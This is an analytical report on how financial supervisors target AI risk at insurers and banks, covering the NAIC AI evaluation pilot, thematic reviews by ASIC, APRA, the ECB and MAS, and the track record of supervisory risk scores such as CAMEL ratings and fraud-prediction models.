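| D | Which types of data the models use, such as income, job history or facial analysis, and where the data come from | Whether the data could lead to unfair treatment |

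A supervisor can begin with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only for low-risk tasks. For example, a health insurer might report six AI systems that help decide whether to approve treatment, four of them introduced in the past year. The supervisor would then send Exhibit B, and might learn that the insurer reviews its governance programme every two years, which is slow for a firm adding systems at that rate. Exhibit C would show when the insurer last tested each of the six models, and Exhibit D which patient data they use. If one model has no test date, an examiner can ask to see that model.

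The design makes it harder for insurers to give empty answers. In the checklist version of Exhibit B, they have to cite the document and page where they address each of 16 topics. They also have to rate their models by inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls. Otherwise, an insurer confident in its controls could rate every model as safe, and the supervisor might never examine those controls.

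Insurers still make some of the decisions that determine what the supervisor sees. They set the criteria for calling a model high-risk, and supervisors may let them set the threshold for a material financial impact too. They also have discretion over which systems they report as directly affecting consumers, because they count a system that suggests a decision to an employee but may leave out one that only provides information. A tool that summarises claim files would probably count as providing information, although a claims handler who reads only the summary will miss whatever the tool omitted. The model inventory, explicitly requested since version 5.0, is a partial safeguard because the supervisor can check it for models whose low rating seems odd.

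### How the pilot states chose companies

The NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) named ten participating states in February. California and Louisiana joined later, and the pilot ran with 12 states from March and was due to end in September. The states agreed to focus on domestic insurers (those based in the state) and to include property, life and health insurance. They also planned to spend more time on high-risk systems than on back-office ones.

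Each state chose its own companies. Some added the questions to an examination they had already scheduled, and others sent them as a separate inquiry. When a company belonged to a larger group, the states coordinated to avoid asking the group twice. By 1 June the states had largely settled on their companies, and at least one had already reached Exhibit C, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). Others were still waiting to send their first questions alongside an examination.

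The pilot companies are therefore a purposive sample, so their answers can't show how common weak AI practice is among American insurers. The exhibits also don't include a score or a rule for choosing companies. The NAIC left the choice of companies to its existing handbooks for examiners and analysts, to avoid conflicting guidance. As a result, the exhibits are better suited to finding the riskiest models within a company than the riskiest companies. To find the riskiest companies with them, a state would have to send at least Exhibit A to every insurer it supervises.

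### Industry objections and the regulators' response

Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups criticised the project heavily before it began. Many of their complaints concerned definitions. At the June meeting, Lindsey Stephani of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies asked whether the working group was reconsidering its definition of AI, and whether predictive and rules-based models were in scope. Coral Manning, a Wisconsin regulator, replied that the pilot states were still collecting comments and would consider written suggestions for the next draft.

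In that draft, the regulators kept generalised linear models, a statistical method that insurers have long used to set prices, but gave them separate columns in Exhibit A. An insurer with 40 such models and no other AI will now look different from one with 40 chatbots and claims models. This is a sensible way to handle a disputed definition, because the supervisor can still see models that can discriminate unfairly, without adding them to other AI in a total that would mean very little.

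At the same meeting, the lawyer Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik passed on companies' doubts that one set of questions could serve both financial examinations and examinations of how companies treat consumers. Companies also found that the draft sometimes used "model" and "system" interchangeably. In version 5.0, the regulators defined an AI model and clarified which parts of Exhibit A cover systems and which cover models. They kept one set of questions for both kinds of examination, and supervisors can cut it down for a narrower inquiry.

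Other objections were about the workload. In a comment letter on version 2.0, a trade group asked the NAIC to drop Exhibit D, calling it an overly burdensome manual process. The regulators kept the exhibit but removed a repetitive column and told supervisors they could tailor the list of data types to the line of business. They also let companies point to information they had already given to another state, provided it was still current.

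After comments from an industry group, the drafters limited several questions in Exhibit B to "material" AI systems, according to notes on the February draft from the NAIC. The limit saves work on trivial tools, but it also narrows what supervisors will see. A company that has never properly assessed a system may not know that it is material, and supervisors most need to hear about those systems.

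Companies also had reason to be careful about what they wrote. Mondaq's legal commentary *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI systems evaluation tool* advised them that a pilot request was partly an early form of examination and could influence which risks supervisors target. Supervisors want questionnaires to inform that choice, but this also gives companies a reason to have a lawyer edit their answers.

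The timetable included further comments in October and a decision on adopting version 7.0 at the Fall National Meeting, where the working group had a session on 16 November, according to the NAIC's *2026 Charges*. The exhibits would remain optional for states after adoption.

Some of the pilot states have gone further on their own. California's insurance department announced a separate survey on how insurers use and govern AI, the role of suppliers and the effects on insurers' operations. Replies are due on 30 December 2026, after a public workshop on 15 December (Insurance Journal, 2026, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*). The department mainly wants to decide whether it needs new safeguards or guidance, and an overview of the industry may be enough for that. To select insurers for examination, it would also have to check and follow up individual answers.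 Connecticut has proposed that insurers continually test the AI they use in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Under such a rule, a supervisor could ask for test results instead of the descriptions of testing it now has to ask for.

### Wrong answers

A firm can give a wrong answer in good faith because it doesn't know what AI it has. Fred Karlinsky, a lawyer who spoke at the working group's June meeting, supported the idea of a comprehensive AI inventory but warned that companies may not be able to identify all their models. A firm may overlook AI embedded in software it has bought, or tools that staff use without approval. The person who fills in the questionnaire can only report what colleagues pass on. More detailed questions won't solve this, because the firm will only give more detail about the models it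 already knows about.

Another firm may know its systems well but define AI narrowly. A pricing manager who is asked about "AI" may think of chatbots and leave out a statistical model that sets every customer's premium. A supervisor can avoid some of these omissions by asking about tasks instead. For example, it can ask which decisions about customers depend on a score or recommendation from software, and then judge for itself which systems count as AI.

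The wrong answers that are hardest to detect describe a written policy that nobody follows. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told the working group in August that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice. When Imsirovic asked about governance, the answer that came back most consistently was that a human was "in the loop". Most of this came up in conversation, and Imsirovic had seen little documentation to support it.

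A questionnaire can test such a claim by asking what the human did. Suppose a claims model made 10,000 recommendations last quarter. The supervisor can ask for the number that employees changed, and for three examples. If employees changed none, the model may be excellent, or they may be approving everything without reading it, so an inspector knows to examine how they review the recommendations. Imsirovic suggested similar evidence to the NAIC working group, such as a case in which a person overruled the system, or a monitoring alert that led the company to restrict a model. Imsirovic considers a dashboard weak evidence of control if it never leads to any change.

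Wrong answers can make a questionnaire worse than choosing firms at random. In the earlier example of 400 firms, of which 20 are weak, suppose that all of them reply. The supervisor flags every firm that uses AI in decisions about customers and admits to at least one gap in its controls. Of the 380 sound firms, 38 admit to a minor gap. Whether the questionnaire does better than random selection then depends on how many of the 20 weak firms admit to a gap.

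| Weak firms that admit a gap (of 20) | Firms flagged in total | Weak firms reached by 30 inspections of flagged firms, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 44 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 39 | 0.8 |

Thirty inspections of firms drawn at random from all 400 would also reach 1.5 weak ones. The questionnaire therefore helps only if weak firms admit gaps more often than sound firms, of which one in ten do. If weak firms admit gaps less often, the supervisor spends its time on well-run firms that were honest about small problems. This could easily happen, because a firm that monitors its models closely knows their faults, while one that monitors nothing may sincerely report that it has none. Even moderate candour makes the questionnaire worthwhile, though. If only six of the 20 weak firms admit a gap, the inspections reach nearly three times as many weak firms as a random draw.

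The supervisor can test how reliable the answers are by checking some of the reassuring ones. Suppose 250 firms report that they test every model before launch. The supervisor picks 20 of them at random and asks for the latest test report. If four cannot produce one, about 20% of the 250 answers are probably false, although the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 44%. That is still enough reason not to treat a "yes" as proof. The check takes a few days of desk work, and firms that hear about it will probably answer more carefully next time.

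The IRS tests tax returns in the same way through random audits, and it also checks them against income records from employers and banks. Supervisors could similarly check firms' answers about AI against suppliers' customer lists. A few suppliers serve a large part of the British market, so lists of their financial customers would reveal some of the firms that wrongly reported using no AI. But not every supervisor can demand these lists, and they would not cover models that firms build themselves.

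The American pilot is another chance to check insurers' answers against what examiners find. The February plan does not include this among its five objectives, though one of them is to find out whether the questions help supervisors understand insurers' use of AI. But some pilot states used the questions in support of full examinations, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). In those examinations, an examiner could record whether the files confirmed each answer, contradicted it or left the matter open. After a few dozen companies, the states would start to see which questions separate weak insurers from sound ones and which get the same reassuring answer from nearly every company.

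## Thematic reviews of selected firms

In a thematic review, a supervisor examines one subject across a selected group of firms. It reads documents and questions staff, so it learns far more about each firm than it would from a questionnaire, but it covers far fewer firms. It can also compare the firms with one another. For example, a supervisor that asks ten banks how often they test their fraud models can tell whether twice a year is frequent or infrequent, which is hard to judge from one bank alone.

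### How a review works

The supervisor starts by choosing a theme, and a narrow one makes firms easier to compare. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops focused on AI for credit scoring and fraud detection (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025, *AI's impact on banking*). ASIC chose a wider theme, any AI that affected consumers, so it had to compare chatbots with pricing models.

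Next, the supervisor selects firms. ASIC used firms' business models and its own intelligence to pick likely users of AI, and APRA picked large firms. The ECB had a better list to work from because it collects data on new technology every year from the banks it supervises directly, 110 of them in 2024. Singh and colleagues report that the ECB chose 13 of the banks that had reported using AI for the purposes it wanted to study.

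The supervisor then demands data and documents. ASIC asked firms what risks they had identified for each use case, how they reduced them and how they monitored the model. It also asked for their AI strategies and policies. With both, a supervisor can check whether a firm applied its policy to a particular model, which the policy alone would not show. One insurer's policy required staff to consider whether to tell consumers about AI. When ASIC asked about a model that directly affected people making claims, the firm replied that it had not applied the policy to models already in use.

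Follow-up questions, in writing or in a meeting, can improve or worsen a supervisor's view of a firm. Very few firms mentioned algorithmic bias (systematic errors that treat some groups unfairly) when they described their use cases to ASIC. When ASIC asked directly, more of them could show that they had considered it, but one said it didn't test for bias at all. A supervisor relying only on the first answers would have grouped all of these firms together.

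The supervisor then compares the firms' answers. Two of the firms ASIC reviewed used models to predict whether borrowers would default. At one, an outside vendor recalibrated the scores, and the firm noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing" and kept no record of the effects. At the other, weekly monitoring picked up unexpected scores, and staff traced the cause and found that no consumers had been harmed. The comparison makes it harder for the first firm to argue that proper checks are impractical.

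Comparing firms also exposes vague terms. Most firms told ASIC that most of their models had a "human in the loop". At some firms this meant a person who used the model's output to make a decision, and at others a person who tested the model from time to time. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) found an even weaker version at some banks, where the human's only role was to explain a credit decision if the customer asked.

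After a thematic review, the supervisor usually publishes its findings without naming the firms and deals with each firm's problems privately. Anonymity makes it easier to publish embarrassing details, which are often the most useful ones for other firms. But a reader may not be able to tell whether "one licensee" was a large bank or a small broker, and so whether the example is relevant.

### ASIC's maturity grid

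ASIC's review gives more detail on individual firms than any other published AI review. ASIC collected data as at December 2023, met with firms in June 2024 and published its report that October.

ASIC had picked likely users of AI, but two of the 23 firms reported no use case that affected consumers. Eleven firms, including those two, reported fewer than six, while three reported more than 100 each. Those three therefore account for at least 303 of the 624 use cases, or nearly half. Percentages of use cases mostly describe a few heavy users and can give the wrong impression of the typical firm. For example, outside suppliers had developed the models in 30% of all use cases, but at 13 of the 23 firms they had developed at least half of the models, and at four firms all of them.

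To compare governance, ASIC placed firms on a spectrum with three broad categories:

- **Latent.** The firm had not considered governance or risks specific to AI. It relied entirely on its general arrangements, so any weakness in those carried over to AI.
- **Leveraged and decentralised.** The firm had considered AI and adapted its existing arrangements, but left much to individual business units. Somebody usually owned each model, though there was not always a senior executive responsible for AI as a whole.
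- **Strategic and centralised.** The firm had an AI strategy, clear accountability across the organisation, reports to the board, and policies that covered AI from design onwards.

ASIC then compared each firm's governance with the nature and scale of its AI use.

| | Less mature governance | More mature governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant AI use** | 2 firms (greatest risk) | 8 firms (managed risk) |
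| **Limited AI use** | 9 firms (low risk) | 4 firms (least risk) |

The two firms in the riskiest cell had started to use AI that affected consumers without systematically considering its particular challenges. Both were relatively small, and neither used or was developing generative AI (which produces text, images or other content). A supervisor that had picked the largest firms, or those using the newest technology, would probably have missed them. Generative AI in this sample was concentrated in the eight firms with significant AI use and mature governance, which had 18 of the 22 generative AI use cases in operation and 23 of the 26 in development.

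The lender with the "black box" credit score, described earlier, reported ten AI use cases but had no AI strategy, no policies on how to design or oversee AI, and no risk rating for any of the ten. It still planned to use more AI because it feared falling behind competitors. If ASIC had ranked its 23 firms by number of use cases, at least six would have come ahead of this lender. The most damaging evidence against it came from the internal report to a senior committee, which a supervisor that asked only for policies might never have seen.

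A firm's place on the grid also depends partly on how good its arrangements look on paper. The maturity categories mostly describe structures such as committees and strategies, which a firm can have while its staff ignore them. The firm with the incomplete model register, for example, had built a system to maintain the register and manage its models, but found while answering ASIC that staff had not always followed it.

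The grid is also relative, since ASIC described the eight firms as mature compared with the others and gave no numerical cut-off for significant use. Another supervisor could copy the categories but would have to set its own thresholds, and might place the same firms differently.

### The limits of ASIC's sample

Two of the 23 firms ASIC reviewed, about 9%, were in the riskiest cell. ASIC chose the firms by judgement, so a standard confidence interval for the share across the industry does not apply. Even if ASIC had drawn them at random, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 28%, or from four to 112 firms in an industry of 400.

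The selection distorts the result, but it isn't clear in which direction. Only firms that use a lot of AI can be in the riskiest cell, so picking likely users probably overstates the share of firms in that cell across the industry. But a supervisor can more easily identify a firm that advertises its AI than one that quietly bought a scoring tool, and the second may well have weaker governance.

ASIC did not test outcomes for consumers, so it could not measure the harm even where it saw poor practice. One firm noticed that a model was underestimating the risk of a group of customers and adjusted it, which raised their prices. Assessments the firm introduced later suggested that some of these customers might qualify for a lower price, but the firm kept using the adjusted model. ASIC found no evidence that the firm had considered the effect on these customers, and could not tell how many had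 paid too much.

The results also aged quickly. Fifty-seven percent of the use cases were less than two years old or still in development. Fourteen of the 23 firms planned to increase their use of AI within a year. Thirteen of those were also improving their governance or planning to, but only one appeared to have improved it before the expected increase. By the time ASIC published the grid, ten months after the date of the data, some firms could already have moved to another cell. The nine firms with limited use and less mature governance most need watching. Most had little AI and few plans for more, but such a firm could enter the riskiest cell by buying a few models from a supplier.

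### Starting with the largest firms

APRA's late-2025 review, by contrast, covered only large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees. The resulting letter to the industry is dated 30 April 2026, according to *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence*, a commentary by the law firm Mallesons.

APRA found that all the firms were using AI, but the maturity of their governance and risk management varied. Boards were keen on the benefits, but many were still acquiring the technical knowledge to challenge management. Boards also relied too much on summaries and vendors' presentations. Most firms accepted that existing prudential standards applied to AI, but few had put governance into practice, and firms tended to treat AI as just another technology. Some depended heavily on one supplier for several uses, and few had tested how they would replace a critical supplier. APRA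 also criticised firms for relying on occasional, sample-based checks of models that change over time.

APRA found that employees were using AI tools outside the approved controls. In many cases, firms relied on telling staff what not to do or on detecting misuse afterwards, and had no technical means of preventing it. Such a firm would truthfully answer "yes" to a questionnaire that asked whether it had a policy on staff use of AI.

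Supervisors have good reasons to begin with large firms. These firms have the most customers, so correcting a fault at one of them protects more people. A failure in a large bank's payment system can also disrupt the rest of the economy, which matters particularly to a prudential supervisor such as APRA. Supervisors can learn about more kinds of AI on each visit, since a large bank may have a hundred use cases and a small lender only three. Large firms also often meet new problems first. For example, APRA found that firms had not yet adapted their system access controls to AI agents. It expected its lessons from large firms to help those at an earlier stage.

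A review limited to large firms would probably have missed ASIC's two riskiest firms. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, found a similar pattern in a larger group. For its *Thematic review of the use of AI in the financial sector* (2025), it surveyed 83 firms, chosen according to risk, and concluded that small and medium-sized firms had more room to improve their practices as their use of AI grew. Large firms had more staff working on AI, and better policies and practices to limit its risks.

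Neither result is conclusive. ASIC's is based on two firms, which were small only relative to the rest of its sample. FIN-FSA relied on firms' own answers, and a lender with 40 employees will naturally have fewer AI staff and policies than a bank with 10,000. The lender's controls need only be proportionate to what its AI does. Still, the two results agree, and no AI review described here found the weakest governance at the largest firms.

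Lessons from large firms may be hard for small ones to apply. APRA expects internal audit teams to have the skills and tools to assess AI independently, but a small mutual bank may have only one or two auditors. A small firm that buys all its models could probably learn more from how one firm in ASIC's review dealt with suppliers. That firm required proof that a model had been independently validated, validated it again itself before use, and arranged for suppliers to notify it of changes. Another firm, which bought most of its models, could not identify the technique behind every model. It told ASIC that suppliers were reluctant to share more than marketing material.

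A supervisor with time to review 11 firms could choose seven large ones and four smaller ones that use bought-in models in decisions about customers. It would still cover the firms that could do the most harm, and it would learn whether the smaller firms have the same problems. A questionnaire could help it find the four smaller firms. Four would be too few to show how common weak practice is among small firms, but enough to warn the supervisor if its advice to the industry was designed for large firms when most of the firms reading it are small.

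APRA's letter also shows less clearly than ASIC's report how widespread each problem was. APRA wrote of "many" boards and "few" firms, and gave no counts, maturity grades or individual cases. Among 11 firms, "few" could mean one or three. These omissions may protect confidentiality, since readers could guess the names of some very large Australian banks from a few details, but they leave other supervisors with little to compare their own results against.

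### Reviews that collect good practice

In mid-2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models. It reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). MAS wanted to gather good practices and share them with the industry, so the paper contains far more about what the banks did well than about what they did badly.

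Most of the banks that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reviewed required developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Some also made developers build the simpler model to show that the complex one performed better. Most banks kept their AI inventories in dedicated software, but a few still used spreadsheets, which MAS considered more likely to go out of date. To decide how strictly to control a model, most banks looked at its potential impact, its complexity and how much they relied on it, including how much it could do without human involvement.

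Inspectors can still use a collection of good practice as a standard for finding weak firms. MAS distinguished between what "most", "some" and "a few" banks did. Most of the reviewed banks made developers justify complex models, so an inspector has reason to look further at a bank that doesn't. An inspector has less reason to do so when a bank doesn't build simpler models for comparison, because only some of the others did. The standard is less fair to an insurer or a small payment firm, although MAS told other financial institutions to refer to the practices too.

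The ECB's workshops were lighter still. The ECB sent each bank questions in advance and held one meeting of three to four hours, either online or partly in person. It had no other contact with the banks for the exercise and planned no follow-up with individual banks. It described the results as self-reported, not as a supervisory assessment. Most banks said they could explain in detail how their AI reached decisions, but they had no common understanding of what explaining a decision meant. Without testing actual explanations, the ECB could not tell which banks' claims were true.

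One advantage of the ECB's choice of 13 banks is that it covered most of the banks under its direct supervision that reported using AI for credit scoring. It included ten of them, which the ECB put at about 67%, so there must have been about 15 in total. If, for example, two of the ten had no AI policy, the number without one among all 15 would be between two and seven, however the ten were chosen, because only five banks were missing. The ECB could have removed this uncertainty by interviewing those five. Supervisors can therefore learn a lot about a small, well-defined group from a purposive sample that covers most of it, although Singh and colleagues rightly warn against generalising from the workshops to the whole sector. The sample covered only about a quarter of the banks that reported using AI for fraud detection, so the range for that group would be much wider.

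FIN-FSA called its exercise a thematic review but gathered the information through a survey. Half of the respondents had an AI strategy, and 82% had rules for people who use AI. FIN-FSA published its conclusions four months after the survey, whereas ASIC took ten months from the date of its data. The Finnish approach is faster and covers more firms, but it has the weaknesses of any questionnaire.

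The most recent publication of this kind is *AI in financial services* (2026), which Britain's FCA published in October. It gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervisory work, its contacts with industry and its AI Lab, which includes programmes for testing AI. These sources reach different kinds of firms. Firms that choose to test their AI with the regulator are probably not among the worst, while supervisors may have looked at others because they were already worried about them. The legal news service Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 firms. That figure would not give a hit rate without the number of firms examined, and it would show little about severity, since a missing document and an untested credit model can both count as failings.

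### Whether other firms change

A thematic review examines only a few firms, so much of its value depends on whether other firms read the findings and act on them. There is little evidence on whether they do, and the evidence from before AI is not encouraging.

In 2018 the ECB published a thematic review of how quickly and accurately banks could add up data on their exposures, for example to find out how much they would lose if a large borrower failed. It issued a guide to this in May 2024. In November 2025, Singh and colleagues still stressed the need to follow up on banks' risk data, partly because AI models depend on good data. The accounting firm Grant Thornton also noted that the ECB had flagged slow progress (*Resilience Redefined*, a commentary on the ECB's priorities for 2026–2028).

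More than seven years after the review, the problem it covered was still on the supervisor's list. The review may still have helped, because banks might have improved even more slowly without it. These accounts also don't separate the banks that the ECB reviewed in 2018 from the ones it left out, so we can't tell from them whether the findings spread. Improving risk data can also require a bank to replace old computer systems, which takes years. A firm could compile an AI inventory or name an owner for each model in a few months, so a review of AI governance might well produce quicker results.

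In Australia, ASIC warned in October 2024 that governance could fall behind the use of AI. About a year later, APRA found that governance at large firms had not kept pace. APRA's finding is weak evidence that ASIC's warning achieved little, because the two authorities examined different aspects of AI, used different standards, and did not set out to measure the same firms twice. AI use was also growing, so a firm could have improved its governance considerably and still fallen further behind.

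Supervisors can put more pressure on firms outside the sample. ASIC has since written to the industry about AI and cyber threats, and Mallesons reports that ASIC directed firms to put the letter before their boards and risk committees. Supervisors can check what firms did with little effort by asking 20 of them, chosen at random, for the minutes. If the minutes record only that directors "noted" the letter, it probably changed little. If they name a person and a deadline, the supervisor can ask for the result after that date.

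Singapore went further and turned its findings into guidelines. MAS began consulting on them in November 2025 and issued them on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions, in proportion to their risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), so a bank outside the original review can't dismiss the findings as being about other banks. The expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over the life of a model in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The process is slow, though. More than four years will have passed between the mid-2024 review and the last of these dates, and the banks MAS visited were only beginning to use generative AI at the time.

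To find out whether a review changes practice at other firms, a supervisor has to measure their practice before it publishes the findings. It could ask 40 firms it did not review when they last tested each model that affects customers, and ask again a year later. If 16 of the 40 had tested all these models in the previous 12 months when first asked, and 24 had when asked again, practice has improved. The published findings might be the reason, but so might a new law, a widely reported failure at another firm, or the first round of questions.

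## Risk scores and their record in financial supervision

A supervisor that has collected questionnaire answers, financial returns and old inspection reports still has to decide which of its 400 firms to visit first. In the earlier calculation, choosing firms by risk score multiplied the number of weak firms found per inspection, even though the score missed half of them. Banking supervisors have used computerised scores since the 1970s, so there is a long record to check.

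### How supervisors build a score

The simplest design is a grid of impact and probability. Staff grade how much harm a firm would cause if something went wrong and how likely that is, then multiply the two grades. If both scales run from 1 to 4, a large bank with good controls might get 4 for impact and 1 for probability, and a small lender with poor controls 1 and 4, so both score 4. But the grades aren't proportional to actual harm or probability, so firms with equal scores can differ tenfold in expected harm. If the bank has a million customers and a 2% chance of a serious AI failure that affects all of them, the expected number of customers affected is 20,000. If the lender has 5,000 customers and a 40% chance of such a failure, it is 2,000. Supervisors should therefore look at both grades and not rely on the product alone.

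Another method is to count warning signs. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and care providers in England, did this with a tool called Intelligent Monitoring. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) describes and tests the tool. The CQC gave each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more public hospitals) 0, 1 or 2 points on each of about 150 indicators, such as death rates, waiting times and reports from whistle-blowers. It then divided the trust's total by the maximum possible. A trust with 100 relevant indicators that got 1 point on five of them and 2 points on two would score 9 out of 200, or 4.5%, just enough to put it in the third-highest of six risk bands. With one point fewer, it would have been in the fourth-highest. All indicators had equal weight, so a poor result for staff flu vaccination added as many points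 as an equally poor death rate.

With a statistical model, the supervisor estimates the weights from past cases. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, built one to predict which American banks would fail. It uses seven items from a bank's accounts, each as a percentage of gross assets: equity capital, net income, investment securities, large certificates of deposit, foreclosed property and two measures of troubled loans. The model is a probit, which has this form:

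P(failure) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₇x₇)

The x's are the seven ratios and the b's are the weights. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the weighted sum into a probability. A sum of −2 means about a 2% chance of failure, and a sum of −1 means about 16%. Cole and Gunther chose the weights that best matched the accounts of late 1985 to the failures of the following years. They then applied these weights to accounts from late 1987 to predict failures between April 1988 and March 1990, so they tested the model on failures they had not used to build it.

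The score or rating then determines how often examiners visit. A 1991 US law required a yearly on-site examination of every bank but allowed 18 months between visits for small banks with plenty of capital and high ratings. Problem banks generally had two examinations a year. *Early warning models for bank supervision*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, explains that supervisors also use scores to bring examinations forward, identify areas of concern and send more experienced examiners to troubled banks.

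### How quickly examiners' ratings go stale

American examiners rate a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity, and then give it an overall rating. The initials spell CAMEL, which became CAMELS when supervisors added sensitivity to market risk. Cole and Gunther compared these ratings with their model's predictions for 9,880 banks, of which 244 failed. They ranked the banks from worst to best by each method and counted the failures among the worst-ranked 10%. They began with recently rated banks, then added banks with progressively older ratings.

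| Ratings included in the comparison | Banks | Failures in the worst 10% by examiners' rating | Failures in the worst 10% by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter only | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Latest two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Latest three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Latest four quarters | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All, including older ones | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |

Fresh ratings were about as accurate as the model, but they became much less accurate after two quarters. Among the 2,008 banks whose ratings were based on accounts from 1986 or earlier, the worst-rated 10% contained 59% of the failures, while the 10% the model ranked worst contained 95%.

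The model was useful even though most of its alarms were false. Of the 988 banks it ranked in the riskiest 10%, about 215 failed, a hit rate of 22%, compared with 2.5% for banks picked at random.

Some of the model's success also came from the examiners' work. During visits they made banks recognise losses on bad loans, and the corrected accounts then went into the model. The comparison is a little unfair to the examiners, because their ratings describe a bank's general condition and were not meant to predict failure. If a supervisor gave a bank a 5 and then rescued it, the rating counted as a false alarm.

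An AI supervisor would find this model hard to copy. The seven ratios cover four of the five CAMEL components but leave out management, the component closest to AI governance. Cole and Gunther also estimated that such models typically need 50 to 100 failures to forecast accurately, and only 11 American banks failed in 1994. AI supervisors have no comparable list of failures.

Bank supervisors have partly solved the shortage of failures by also training models to predict downgrades in examiners' ratings. Downgrades are more common than failures, but a model trained on them learns to predict examiners' opinions, including their mistakes. Supervisors also use screens, which are simple tests such as a limit on a single ratio. They can add a screen as soon as they notice a new danger, whereas a statistical model can include the danger only after it has harmed enough banks. A screen for AI could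 pick out every firm that lets a model refuse customers and hasn't tested that model for a year.

### Northern Rock

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), the predecessor of the FCA, used a framework called ARROW to identify risks from firms. The FSA's assessment of the bank Northern Rock is the best-known example of a low risk rating that proved wrong.

Northern Rock had become Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender by relying on short-term borrowing from other banks instead of customers' deposits, according to an American embassy cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*. In February 2006 an ARROW panel put the bank on the lightest supervisory regime and extended the time between major risk reviews from two years to three, The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* reports. In August 2007 banks stopped lending to one another. Northern Rock had to ask the Bank of England for help, depositors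 rushed to withdraw their money, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

The FSA's internal auditors then reviewed how it had supervised Northern Rock since January 2005. They found that supervisors had not rigorously followed up with the bank's management on the vulnerability of its business model as markets changed. Too few people were supervising the bank, and their own managers had not properly checked the quality and intensity of the work (*FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock*, 2008).

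The panel also had limited evidence. It saw other FSA staff's conclusions from their meetings with Northern Rock but no detailed records, according to a trade-press comment piece reposted by EMAG, a group of Equitable Life policyholders. Between the panel's decision and the crisis, the FSA held only one set of its regular "close and continuous" meetings with the bank, in April 2007.

The longer interval between reviews probably mattered less than it seems, because even on the old two-year cycle the next major review would have come in February 2008, five months after the run on Northern Rock. Supervisors' realistic chance to notice the problem was through contact between reviews, and the low rating gave them a reason to have less of it. But more contact might not have saved the bank. *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) reported that the FSA's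 chief executive, Hector Sants, called the supervision unacceptable but said it was "impossible to judge" whether this had affected the outcome.

A similar mistake could easily happen with AI. A bank might get a low risk rating in January because it uses AI only to summarise meetings, and then launch a model in March that refuses loan applications. If the next review is three years away, the supervisor needs the bank to report the change, and someone has to be responsible for reading the report and revising the rating.

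### Fraud at American investment advisers

Most large investment advisers in the United States must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Each year they must also file Form ADV, which discloses their conflicts of interest and past violations. Dimmock and Gerken (2011), in *Finding Bernie Madoff*, tested whether these disclosures could predict fraud. They collected the 2001 to 2006 filings of 13,853 advisers and matched them to frauds that the SEC had acted on by July 2010.

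Advisers with past regulatory violations were more likely to commit fraud, even though many of the violations were minor. Advisers were also more likely to commit fraud if they paid others to refer clients, had a financial interest in their clients' trades, or employed brokers in-house. One such firm, K.W. Brown, bought securities through its affiliated brokerage, waited to see how the price moved, then kept the profitable trades for itself and gave the losing ones to clients. The SEC uncovered this during a routine examination in March 2003, but the firm carried on until March 2004.

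Whether an adviser held its clients' assets itself did not significantly predict fraud, although the SEC's proposed reforms after the Madoff scandal focused on this. In the main model, having a chief compliance officer with no other job did not significantly predict fraud either. So an AI supervisor should be careful about giving a firm a better score just because it has appointed a head of AI governance.

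Dimmock and Gerken set the model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of clean cases, where a case is one firm in one year. At that level, it caught 150 of 517 cases of fraud, or 29%, and raised 2,673 false alarms. Only about one flag in 19 was correct, but that is more than five times the rate expected by chance. A supervisor that inspected 30 flagged firms at random would expect to visit 1.6 fraudulent ones, compared with 0.3 if it chose from all advisers.

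Excluding the Madoff and Stanford frauds, the flagged cases accounted for about 41% of the money lost, so the model caught some large frauds too. It was better at predicting new frauds (38%) than ones already under way (26%), and much weaker for advisers with no disclosed violations. The published version, *Predicting fraud by investment managers* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2012), reports the same 29% overall. With its weights unchanged, the model later caught about 20% of the known frauds from 2007 to 2011, with false alarms still below 5%. The disclosures remained useful, but a supervisor that planned its inspections around the original 29% would have found fewer frauds than it expected.

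These results cover only detected frauds, which lasted a median of five and a half years. If the SEC watches past offenders more closely, it will catch more of their frauds, and past violations will seem to predict fraud better than they do. Dimmock and Gerken looked for signs of this bias by checking whether their predictors were related to how long frauds lasted. They found no significant relationship, which is reassuring, but their test could not include frauds that nobody found.

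### A score that failed in English hospitals

Hospitals provide a stricter test, because the CQC had committed to inspecting every trust whatever its score. Griffiths and colleagues compared the ratings from 103 inspections with the last score each trust had received beforehand. Large teams of specialists visited the trusts and rated each one Outstanding, Good, Requires improvement or Inadequate.

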